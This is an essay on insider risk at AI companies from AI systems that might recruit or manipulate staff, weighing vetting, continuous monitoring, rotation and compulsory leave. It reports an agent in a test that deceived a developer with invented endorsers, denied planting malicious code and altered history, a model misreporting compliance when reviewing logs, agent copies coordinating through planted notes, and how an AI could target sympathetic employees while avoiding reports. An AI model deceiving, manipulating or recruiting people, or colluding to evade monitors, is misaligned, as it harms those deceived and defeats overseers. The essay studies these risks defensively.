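Blake Lemoine's case shows how far an employee may go for an AI, even one that, as far as anyone knows, was not trying to recruit him. In 2021 Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began talking to the company's chatbot system, LaMDA, to check whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language. According to Nitasha Tiku's report in The Washington Post in June 2022, he came to believe that it was sentient, or able to have feelings and experiences. After Google's managers dismissed his claim, he invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of a congressional committee. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. He published transcripts of his conversations with LaMDA, and Google fired him the following month.

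Lemoine acted openly and did not copy the model or disable any safeguard. He told Wired that LaMDA had asked him for the lawyer. The request doesn't show that the system had a plan, since a chatbot can produce such a request by continuing a conversation about its rights. But an employee did carry it out for a system far weaker than today's, and doing so badly damaged his career.

Google replied that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had made claims like Lemoine's. That is reassuring about the typical employee, but less so for a company where thousands of people talk to a much more capable system every day and someone with Lemoine's convictions might have access to the weights.

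### Deception

The best evidence on deception comes from a July 2026 exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, in which AI agents had to break into a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 runs, and in 10 of these an agent took unauthorized actions on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

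A single Mythos 5 agent caused most of the trouble. It treated two unconnected software developers as part of the exercise because of a few coincidences in names and web addresses. It then tried for 34 hours to get malicious code into a public project that one of them maintained, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent invented people to press the maintainer into accepting the code, and had one of them vouch for another. It timed the endorsements to look independent, The Record reported, citing AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and altered the project's visible history. The maintainer refused the code.

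The test conditions explain some of this. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct prompts. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and cautioned that a few events under unusual conditions don't show how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

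It is also unclear to what extent the agent believed its targets were real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged GitHub, the website hosting the project, to be "genuinely real", but the agent seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated this for AISI by replaying the attack in simulation. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although it mostly answered correctly when asked directly whether the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They concluded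 that the model was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", favoring whatever conclusion let it carry on with the task.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and the other six models in 8% or fewer. Anthropic's newer models had rates close to zero, but they also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its surroundings were fake, which makes its result hard to interpret as well.

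The agent was trying to finish a task, and a person stood in the way. Such an ordinary motive is worrying for staff at AI companies because it means a model with no long-term plan could try to recruit one of them, and people looking for signs of a plot in its reasoning would find none. The maintainer resisted, but he was dealing with strangers who wanted him to accept their code. An employee might find it harder to resist an assistant that had usually been right before.

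### Opinions and costly actions

Blackmail and fake accounts are fairly crude. The most relevant evidence on whether an AI could persuade an employee comes from persuasion experiments. But most of these measure what people think after a conversation, and a recruiter needs someone to act.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test of whether AI can change people's opinions. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to prepare for about eight hours. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the AI by 12.9.

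The AI's advantage seems to have come from making far more factual claims in each conversation. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it.

The team also let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. But after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after four and a half months its effect on a new donation was too small to detect.

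In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which suggests that an AI recruiter might do better to find a sympathetic employee than to convert a hostile one.

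*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study that tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The model could change people's beliefs and behavior, including their choices about real money. How often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether people changed their minds. A company that searched its logs for manipulative phrases could therefore miss the conversations that influenced people most.

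*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* describes a 2025 experiment in which Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions correctly, so being misled cost participants money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at steering them toward both right and wrong answers.

None of these actions is as serious as betraying an employer. Someone who copies a model's weights risks their job and perhaps prison, whereas the participants risked an email address or a little money. They also had no prior relationship with the AI and no training in how it might try to influence them. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* noted in 2025 that researchers had not yet tested whether a model could manipulate someone into disabling oversight or handing over sensitive data.

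The experiments involved one short conversation, but an employee might have thousands. Effects that fade over months may last if the AI renews them every day. Expertise may not protect people much. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who already knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

### How an AI recruiter differs from a human one

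Human recruiters have to travel, arrange meetings and move money, and counterintelligence officers often catch them through the traces these activities leave. An AI that employees already use at work doesn't need to do any of this. It could make a harmful request after months of useful help, so there may be no first approach for anyone to notice.

A human recruiter also handles a limited number of people, while the same AI may talk to everyone in the company. This makes a colleague's second opinion a weaker check, since the colleague may have asked the same system. The fake endorsements in the AISI incident were a crude version of this problem. Separate copies of an AI may also work together. In another part of that incident, an agent left instructions and account details on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

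An AI could manipulate only the people most susceptible to it. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* cites a 2025 study by Williams and colleagues in which models trained to earn good ratings from users learned to manipulate vulnerable users while behaving properly with the rest. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily conclude that such a system was safe.

The company's log of these conversations partly makes up for this. If one employee reports an approach, the company can search everyone else's conversations for the same pattern. But the log doesn't cover the AI that employees use at home and on their own phones, and an AI could also reach them through a false identity or a hired stranger.

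Companies increasingly leave reading the log to other AI models. Lynch and colleagues tested whether such models report honestly by giving them transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds and asking whether the AI had complied. When the prompt said that a truthful answer would help train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 85.6% of the time. When the prompt reversed the consequence, this fell to 16.7%. A stricter definition of compliance cut the original figure to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to answer. Models from other companies were much more accurate, although the researchers had picked transcripts on subjects that Claude models tend to care about. A model that sympathized with an AI's attempt to win over an employee might likewise fail to report it, so it would be sensible to have models from different developers read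 the logs and to have people check some of them.

### Could an AI fail with almost everyone and still succeed?

There are good reasons to doubt that an AI could recruit trained staff. The measured effects are mostly on opinions and shrink within months, and the actions people took required little of them. Lemoine, the best-known employee to have taken an AI's side, did so in public. The maintainer in the AISI incident turned down a determined and dishonest agent.

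These facts are about typical people and single attempts, but an AI could try many employees over a long period and may need only one to agree. If each of 2,000 employees independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree would be 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%.

That figure leaves out the risk to the AI. Suppose each approach ends in recruitment with probability p, in a report that stops the AI with probability r, and otherwise in nothing, and that the AI keeps trying until one or the other happens. The chance that it recruits someone before anyone reports it is:

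p / (p + r)

If each person approached has a 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing (p) and a 1 in 10 chance of reporting the approach (r), the AI has about a 1% chance of recruiting someone before anyone reports it. If the approaches are so subtle that r is also 1 in 1,000, the chance rises to 50%. Halving p would then lower it to 33%, while raising r to 1 in 100 would lower it to 9%. These probabilities are invented, and a patient AI would improve its odds by approaching the most sympathetic people first and dropping the subject whenever someone hesitated. Even so, training staff to recognize and report an approach may do more good than trying to make them impossible to persuade.

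## Vetting staff before hiring and during employment

The most obvious defense against recruitment is to employ only people who would refuse it. Employers try to identify these people by vetting them before hiring and, where vetting is continuous, for as long as they keep their access. No one has an established way to vet someone for susceptibility to an AI, so the best evidence comes from governments, which have spent decades vetting people whom foreign spies might approach.

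### How a security clearance works

According to a RAND guide for applicants, American agencies vet people to decide whether they are fit for a government job, whether they can hold a position of public trust, and whether they can hold a security clearance or another sensitive post. A clearance only makes someone eligible for access to classified information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023).

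A government investigation begins with a long questionnaire, which investigators compare with official records and with what other people say about the applicant. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) contrasts this with ordinary commercial checks, which typically cover only criminal records and past employment. The government also looks at finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. Applicants give fingerprints, some take a polygraph test, and a false answer can have legal consequences.

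An adjudicator then judges the file against 13 guidelines on subjects such as foreign influence, money, alcohol and criminal conduct. Few facts disqualify a person automatically. The adjudicator considers how serious and recent a problem is, and what the person has done about it. For example, someone who is steadily paying off a hospital bill is less of a concern than someone with money they cannot explain.

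According to *Background Investigations*, an official guide for applicants, the agency that requested the investigation makes the final decision. That agency may badly want to hire the person. In Britain, press reports in April 2026 said that the Foreign Office's top civil servant had granted Peter Mandelson the clearance he needed as ambassador to Washington, although Mandelson had failed vetting. An AI company could be similarly tempted to clear a star researcher who had failed vetting.

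Someone who is refused a clearance or loses one can appeal. The agency sends a statement of reasons, and the person can reply in writing or ask for a hearing, according to Mondaq. The procedure differs between government staff and contractors. A private employer that copied the checks would also need to set up an appeals process, because vetting raises suspicions about many innocent people.

Gekker and colleagues interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society about AI security, then held a workshop to rank priorities. Adapting government background checks for AI staff in sensitive roles ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness. This could mean extending government clearances to these staff, or borrowing parts of the process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance.

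The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues takes the second approach. Its lowest level requires only baseline checks, while its top two levels add verified interviews with the employee and with references. Some obligations continue after the employee leaves. Thiergart and colleagues describe these measures as the closest private companies can feasibly come to a government clearance, and warn that companies may still need government help to withstand the most capable states.

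### Most spies were loyal when they were hired

PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research center on personnel security, has studied Americans convicted of espionage-related offenses since the Second World War. They number more than 200, out of an estimated 20 million or more people who held clearances over the same period. All but one of those convicted appear to have entered government service without hostile intentions. Their first vetting was probably correct at the time, and they turned to spying later, after developing problems such as financial need, a severe grievance or divided loyalties.

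This strongly favors checks during employment, because an entry check can only examine the person who applies, and most of these people changed afterward. But the figures don't show that entry checks are useless, since they leave out any hostile applicants whom the checks rejected or deterred, as well as spies whom nobody caught. A well-trained infiltrator might be especially likely to escape conviction, so the true number who joined in order to spy could be higher than one.

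Hiring is also the best time to verify a person's identity, because later monitoring cannot make up for hiring someone under a false one. Gekker and colleagues point out that North Korean operatives have obtained American technology jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. Some used "laptop farms", where an accomplice keeps the company's computers running in the United States while the operative works from abroad.

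The one exception in the PERSEREC research is Ana Montes. Cuban intelligence had already recruited her when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and the entry check, which exists to catch such cases, missed her. She became one of the agency's leading analysts on Cuba, passed a polygraph test in 1994, and kept spying until the FBI arrested her in 2001.

Aldrich Ames followed the more common path of turning against his employer after being hired. He had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994. He had paid $540,000 in cash for a house, and in 1989 a colleague reported that he seemed to be living beyond his means. The CIA was slow to investigate his spending, which was a better clue than his polygraph results.

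A polygraph records signs of stress such as breathing, blood pressure and sweating, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. A calm liar can therefore pass, and a nervous but honest person can fail. Ames and Montes both passed polygraphs while spying, which shows that the test can miss a spy, although two cases aren't enough to estimate how often it does. A polygraph also wouldn't help identify an employee whom an AI had recruited by deception, because the test is meant to detect deliberate lies and that person would sincerely deny having done anything wrong.

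### From five-yearly reviews to continuous vetting

For decades, agencies reinvestigated people with a top-secret clearance every five years and people with a secret clearance every ten, according to MeriTalk. Between reviews, they relied mainly on employees to report their own problems. Some convicted spies later said they had seen the five-year gap as an opportunity. A few stepped up their spying and planned to leave the government before the next review.

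Continuous vetting is meant to close this gap. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* describes how it works:

1. Automated checks search criminal, terrorism and financial databases, as well as public records, at any time while a person holds a clearance.
2. A match produces an alert, and staff assess whether it is valid and worth pursuing.
3. Investigators and adjudicators gather the facts.
4. The agency helps the person deal with the problem or, in some cases, suspends or revokes the clearance.

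William Lietzau, then DCSA's director, told reporters that the agency would now learn the next day if, for example, a clearance holder was charged with drunk driving (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Under the old system, it might not have found out for years unless the employee reported the charge.

The US government moved from periodic reinvestigations to continuous vetting in stages. DVIDS's *DCSA Enrolls U.S. Security Clearance Holders in Continuous Vetting Program*, an official announcement from 2021, describes an interim version that continuously checked seven sources of records. The full version would replace periodic reinvestigations entirely. Agencies now find problems faster, but the standard for what counts as serious has changed much less. CHCOC, a council of federal personnel chiefs, tells agencies in its guidance on lower-risk government jobs to resolve alerts in much the same way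 as adverse findings from a periodic reinvestigation.

Faster information should help, but it's unclear how much harm the new system prevents. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported that about three-quarters of eligible national-security staff in the executive branch were enrolled in automated checks by March 2021. It also found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had not assessed how well the program performed. Counting enrollments or alerts can't replace that assessment, since a system could generate thousands of alerts about offenses such as drunk driving without detecting any spies.

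Automated checks also detect only events that leave a record. They might have flagged Ames's finances much sooner, but a credit report would not show that an employee has come to believe an AI deserves its freedom, or that they trust an AI's false account of events. An AI company holds some more relevant records, such as employees' conversations with its internal models, but using them for vetting would be far more intrusive than checking for arrests.

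### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 covered staff, and five of them are compromised. Its screening test catches 90% of compromised people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. That would be very good for a test of loyalty, which is hard to observe.

The test will catch 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 of the compromised staff on average. It will also flag 0.05 × 4,995, or about 250, innocent people. Someone who has just failed the test therefore has less than a 2% chance of being compromised. The problem is the base rate, meaning how common the condition is before anyone is tested. If p is the base rate, s the share of compromised people the test catches, and f the share of innocent people it flags, then:

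chance that a flagged person is compromised = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The PERSEREC figures imply a much lower base rate than 5 in 5,000. More than 200 spies among more than 20 million people is roughly 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a company of 5,000 would have an average of 0.05 compromised people, so it would usually have none. The table applies the same test at three base rates.

| Base rate | Expected number compromised among 5,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
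| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 250 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 4.5 | 250 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 45 | 248 | 15% |

In 2003, a committee of the US National Research Council calculated how polygraph screening would perform on a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included 10 spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Raising the threshold for flagging someone would spare most of the innocent people but miss most of the spies.

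Repeated testing produces more false alarms. If the company's test wrongly flags 5% of innocent employees each year and the errors are independent, an innocent employee has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) of at least one false alarm within five years. Real errors would probably not be independent, because the same unusual but innocent people might fail every time. Fewer people would then come under suspicion, but those who did would have a much worse experience.

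A second, different test can greatly shorten the list of suspects. If investigators examined the 254 or so flagged people with another method that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, about four compromised and 12 innocent people would remain. About a quarter of the remaining suspects would then be compromised, but the two tests together would miss one in five compromised people. In practice the second test is an investigation, and at 20 hours per person, investigating everyone on the first list would take about 5,000 hours.

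How a company responds when a test flags someone therefore matters as much as the test's accuracy. A 2% chance that someone is compromised may justify a friendly conversation or a closer look at their recent permissions, but it can't justify firing them.

The number of flags is also poor evidence of whether a company is safe. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests that a low number, together with thorough vetting and strong deterrence, could support a safety case. The paper also warns that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate insider risk. In this example, the test would flag about 250 people if nobody were compromised and about 254 if five people were, but chance alone could easily change the count by 15. A low number might also mean only that the test rarely catches anyone.

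### Does the historical rate still hold?

The rate of 1 in 100,000 is a rough guide even to ordinary espionage. It counts only convictions, so the true rate was certainly higher. But it also counts everyone caught over about 70 years, which overstates how many people are compromised at any one time, the figure a company needs. Neither error changes the basic result. Even if there were ten spies for every one convicted, more than 99% of the alarms in the example would be false.

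Recruitment by an AI might change the rate much more, because an AI that everyone uses at work could approach the entire staff. If 1 in 1,000 agreed, a hundred times the historical rate, the company in the example would have its five compromised staff.

That is a reason to take a higher rate seriously, but it is not evidence that the rate has risen, because reaching more people does not necessarily mean persuading more of them. Even if the rate were 1 in 100, a thousand times the historical figure, about 85% of alarms would still be false, as the table shows.

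A larger difference may be that AI recruitment would happen in clusters. Spies working for different countries mostly succeed or fail independently, but the same misaligned model could try to recruit people across an entire company at once. Suppose there is a 99% chance that no AI has recruited anyone and a 1% chance that one has recruited 50 people. The expected number of recruits is only 0.5, but a single confirmed case would mean that another 49 people were probably compromised too.

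The base rate would then rise from almost zero to 1 in 100, and a test that was barely worth running before would become useful. It therefore makes sense for a company to prepare more searching checks in advance and hold them back until it has a confirmed case. That would spare staff constant suspicion in normal times, but someone would have to discover the first case another way.

### What would vetting for recruitment by AI look for?

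Vetting can only search for something that investigators can observe. The candidates below differ greatly in how much evidence supports them.

| What vetting might measure | Evidence of a link to betrayal | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debt | Money troubles recur among convicted spies | Most people in debt never betray anyone, and an AI may not offer money |
| Grievance | Severe grievances also recur among convicted spies | The employee may be right |
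| Isolation | Indirect at best | It is common, and people will hide it if it costs them their job |
| Dependence on a chatbot | None established | Covered staff use AI all day for work |
| Views on AI rights | Isolated cases, such as Blake Lemoine's | It punishes belief |

Debt and grievance are the best-supported warning signs, but the evidence comes from people who volunteered or were approached by human recruiters. It is also weaker than it looks, because studies of convicted spies show how many had money problems, not how many people with money problems became spies. Debt would matter most if an AI could offer a convincing reward. An employee whom the AI deceives or persuades with a sincere argument may have no money problems.

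Grievance probably carries over better as a warning sign. In the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, the AI chose a junior researcher who was worried about her company's conduct and gave her evidence that the worry was justified. A vetting team could flag such worries, but employees who object to a misleading safety result are the people a company should want to keep. If objecting leads to extra scrutiny, fewer people will object openly, and the unhappy ones may find an AI easier to talk to than a manager. It would be better to resolve the grievance where possible.

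The closest evidence on isolation comes from an experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which models learned to manipulate vulnerable users but not others. This suggests that some people are at higher risk, but the experiment did not involve an AI asking employees to betray their company. Asking staff about loneliness or mental health can backfire. Many employees fear that treatment will end their careers, although US agencies deny or revoke clearances solely on psychological grounds for only about 5 people in 100,000. Someone who avoids a therapist because of this fear could end up confiding in a chatbot instead.

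Dependence on a chatbot seems more directly relevant, but hours of use are almost useless as a measure of it when a company tells its engineers to work with AI all day. More specific behavior might be informative, such as hiding conversations or following an AI's instructions when they conflict with company rules. No research has yet established that either predicts recruitment. Surveying staff about whether they feel attached to a model would be simple, but they could easily lie in their answers.

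Views on AI rights are the worst criterion for screening staff. Such beliefs can contribute to a breach, as when Lemoine, who believed that LaMDA was sentient, broke Google's confidentiality policy on its behalf. But suppose that a company has 5,000 staff, of whom five are compromised and 500 think AI systems might have morally important interests. Even if all five came from this group, 99% of the group would be innocent. Screening for these views would also discourage people from working on AI welfare and teach other staff to conceal their opinions. The government's guidelines offer a better model because they concentrate on conduct, such as sabotage or deliberately breaking security rules.

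A company could instead test behavior directly. Many employers already send staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks the link and who reports the email. In a similar exercise, an internal AI could give employees ordinary help for several weeks, then ask for something small but forbidden, such as a colleague's password. The company would learn how often staff comply and how often they report the request, which are two of the most important measures in recruitment.

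Failing one such exercise would say little about whether an employee would help an AI escape, so the exercises are better suited to training than to deciding whom to fire. Staff might also start to assume that every strange request is a test and stop taking real ones seriously. The company would have to tell employees that exercises happen and treat every report as real until someone had checked it.

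### The dispute over foreign nationals

In 2026, the US debate over vetting AI staff was mainly about nationality. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter as requiring a license before the company could provide either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person" anywhere. This included foreign employees working in the United States. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it cut off everyone.

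The letter relied on the existing concept of a deemed export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country of nationality. Defense contractors and chip makers have been subject to this rule for decades. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes applying it to an AI model, and to mere access to one, as new.

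Foreign employees seem to have lost access because of a dispute about the product, not because of suspicion of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason for the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the model. A second letter on June 26 exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5, and the government lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

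The episode still alarmed the industry. The Just Security article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models altogether, until the companies objected. The government could also send a similar letter about any future model.

Meanwhile, the government was offering to help companies vet their staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued about a week before the letter to Anthropic, gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop security partnerships with willing companies. It lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as a possible form of help, along with sharing threat intelligence and testing defenses together.

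Supporters of tighter limits on foreign staff can point to some real cases. Linwei Ding stole Google's AI secrets, and prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, of bugging a conference room at OpenAI. In Mint's *AI national security threat*, Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, argues that a spy can do damage without stealing a whole model. Knowing what a company is working on, and with whom, can be valuable enough. Foreign governments may also be able to pressure their citizens through relatives at home. A company can check nationality quickly, whereas a review of someone's contacts depends partly on what they choose to disclose.

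Opponents of a ban reply that the United States would lose much of the workforce behind its lead in AI. The Just Security article cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the country in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. By another count, 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. China is recruiting these researchers, so a ban meant to guard against China could end up giving it their skills.

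Nationality is also a crude predictor of espionage. Alfozan was a lawful permanent resident, and US export rules generally don't count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a ban on foreign persons using that definition would not have affected his access. Ames and Montes were both American citizens, but that is weak evidence, because only citizens can normally get a clearance. For the same reason, the PERSEREC figures can't show whether foreign nationals are riskier.

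A review of Alfozan's contacts might have been more useful, since it would at least have given a vetting officer something to ask about. The Indian Express reported that he often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to hire him for an AI startup in Saudi Arabia. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and neither allegation would prove espionage even if true, since people receive job offers and look up colleagues' travel for ordinary reasons.

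The Just Security article proposes vetting AI staff under rules adapted from those for defense technology. The defense rules cover "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business ties there. Most AI staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watchlists. Staff who use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking, would also have their contacts reviewed. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face the most rigorous checks, repeated throughout their employment.

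Nationality would still play some part in the decision. Some work would require an export license for each foreign employee, who could not do that work while the application was pending. Under the stricter rules on military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals. Companies might have to exclude them from certain weapons-related tests, but not from working with the models in general.

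State law also complicates vetting. In California, an employer that commissions an outside investigation of a job candidate must disclose the investigation's nature and scope, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. If the federal government helped with vetting, it could keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation. But the employee could then lose a job without learning why, unless the arrangement also included something like the statement of reasons and hearing that the security clearance system provides.

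Government vetting would be much less useful against an AI that tries to recruit staff. Federal agencies know a lot about foreign intelligence officers, but their databases don't show who might be persuaded by a chatbot. Nationality is little help in predicting this either, because an AI can flatter, deceive or argue with Americans as easily as anyone else. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, was an American army veteran.

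An employee whose visa depends on the job may be more vulnerable to threats because they have more to lose from an accusation of misconduct, and an AI with access to company email could discover their visa status. They may also be afraid to report being approached by an AI. Tighter rules on foreign staff would increase that fear, while a company could reduce it at little cost by promising that nobody will lose visa sponsorship for reporting an AI.

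## Rotating staff and requiring two people for critical actions

Vetting will miss some people, and others will change after they pass it. A company can arrange work so that one compromised employee cannot do much harm for long. It can rotate staff, and it can adopt a two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to take part in a critical action, such as copying model weights or switching off a monitor.

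Rotation cuts short relationships that could turn into recruitment, and it brings in a successor who may notice what the predecessor hid. Neither benefit is certain, because a recruiter may not need long and some kinds of harm leave nothing for a successor to find.

### Does rotation reduce bribery?

In 1998 the German government issued a directive to rotate staff regularly in sensitive posts, as a precaution against corruption. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the idea with a game in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. One player had the role of a firm and the other that of a public official, although the instructions used neutral language and never mentioned bribery. Each of the 30 rounds went as follows:

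1. The firm could offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, the experiment's currency. Making an offer cost 2 talers.
2. If the official accepted, the official received three times the offer. Both players then faced a 0.3% chance of disqualification, which wiped out everything they had earned in the game.
3. The official chose between an honest decision, which paid each player 36 talers, and a manipulated one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30. A manipulated decision also took 3 talers from each of the 16 other participants in the session.

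An official who cared only about money would take the bribe and still choose the honest decision, because it pays 6 talers more. A firm that expected this would offer nothing. Bribery in this game therefore depends on trust, and people who deal with each other repeatedly have more chances to build that trust.

In an earlier experiment, 18 fixed pairs played this game together for all 30 rounds. Abbink re-matched 54 new players at random in every round, so that nobody knew whom they were facing. The average offer fell 44%, from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of rounds with a manipulated decision fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials who received an offer also returned the favor less often than those in fixed pairs.

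Later experiments also found that rotation made officials less likely to return favors, but their results for firms were mixed. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favors. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer bad decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, Bühren (2020) ran bribery games in both countries, and officials in both returned fewer favors to strangers. German firms seemed to expect this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. If the same pattern held for an AI, rotation might not reduce how often it approached staff, but fewer staff would go along with it.

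These games are about trading favors, so they are most relevant to an AI that offers rewards or slowly builds a sense of obligation. They provide little evidence about an employee whom an AI has deceived or sincerely convinced. Even ordinary bribery does not always require a long relationship. Abbink points out that bribes have influenced votes on where to hold the Olympic Games, although a city and a committee member may deal with each other only once.

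Evidence from real workplaces is hard to collect. Abbink explains that nobody can measure hidden corruption well, and that governments often introduce rotation after a scandal, when officials are being more careful anyway. U4, an anti-corruption research center, describes customs administrations that move officials between offices at regular intervals, and cites estimates that corruption costs some developing countries 30% or more of their customs revenue. Those losses explain why customs administrations rotate staff, but the popularity of rotation doesn't show that it works.

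### Compulsory leave

Banks use a cheaper measure, which is to require time away from work. In a 1996 letter, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, advised that employees in sensitive positions should spend at least two consecutive weeks away from their duties. It reasoned that most frauds and embezzlements require the wrongdoer to be continually present. Someone hiding a theft may have to keep altering records and answering awkward questions.

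Under the accompanying *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (revised 2025), an absence is effective only if the bank blocks the employee's remote access and colleagues don't carry out the employee's instructions. Most importantly, somebody else must do the employee's daily work. Managers may grant exceptions, but they should document them and tell the bank's internal auditors. A bank can rotate assignments instead of requiring leave.

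An AI company could copy this almost directly. While a reviewer was away, another person would handle the same queue of AI actions and check a sample of the reviewer's recent approvals. The company would also block the reviewer from talking to its internal AI, since those conversations could carry instructions in either direction. Two weeks away each year would take up about 4% of a reviewer's time, and ordinary vacation might cover it.

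Mandatory leave would be best at exposing schemes that need regular attention, such as an unrecorded copy of a model running on company machines or an alert that someone dismisses every morning. Similarly, an embezzler can't keep the accounts looking right while on vacation. Leave would be less effective against an AI that can wait, since it could behave well for two weeks and resume the scheme when its accomplice came back.

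### Overseers who change sides

The case of FBI agent John Connolly shows what can happen when one person manages a dangerous source for years. In 1975 Connolly persuaded James "Whitey" Bulger, a Boston gangster, to inform on the Italian Mafia. The House Committee on Government Reform (2003) heard that Bulger repeatedly avoided arrest because Connolly illegally leaked information to him. According to a federal court's opinion in *McIntyre v. United States*, Bulger and his associate Stephen Flemmi murdered John McIntyre in 1984, after information from Connolly led them to identify him as a government informant. Prosecutors indicted Bulger in 1995, but Connolly had warned him and he had already fled. CBS News reported that a jury convicted Connolly in 2002 of protecting gangsters.

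Connolly was supposed to control Bulger, but he also had a reason to protect him because Bulger gave him information. A new handler after five years would not have had a friendship with Bulger and might have asked why investigations of him kept failing. A second agent at every meeting would have made private leaks riskier. But Connolly had already retired from the FBI when he warned Bulger of the indictment, so moving him to another post might not have ended the relationship.

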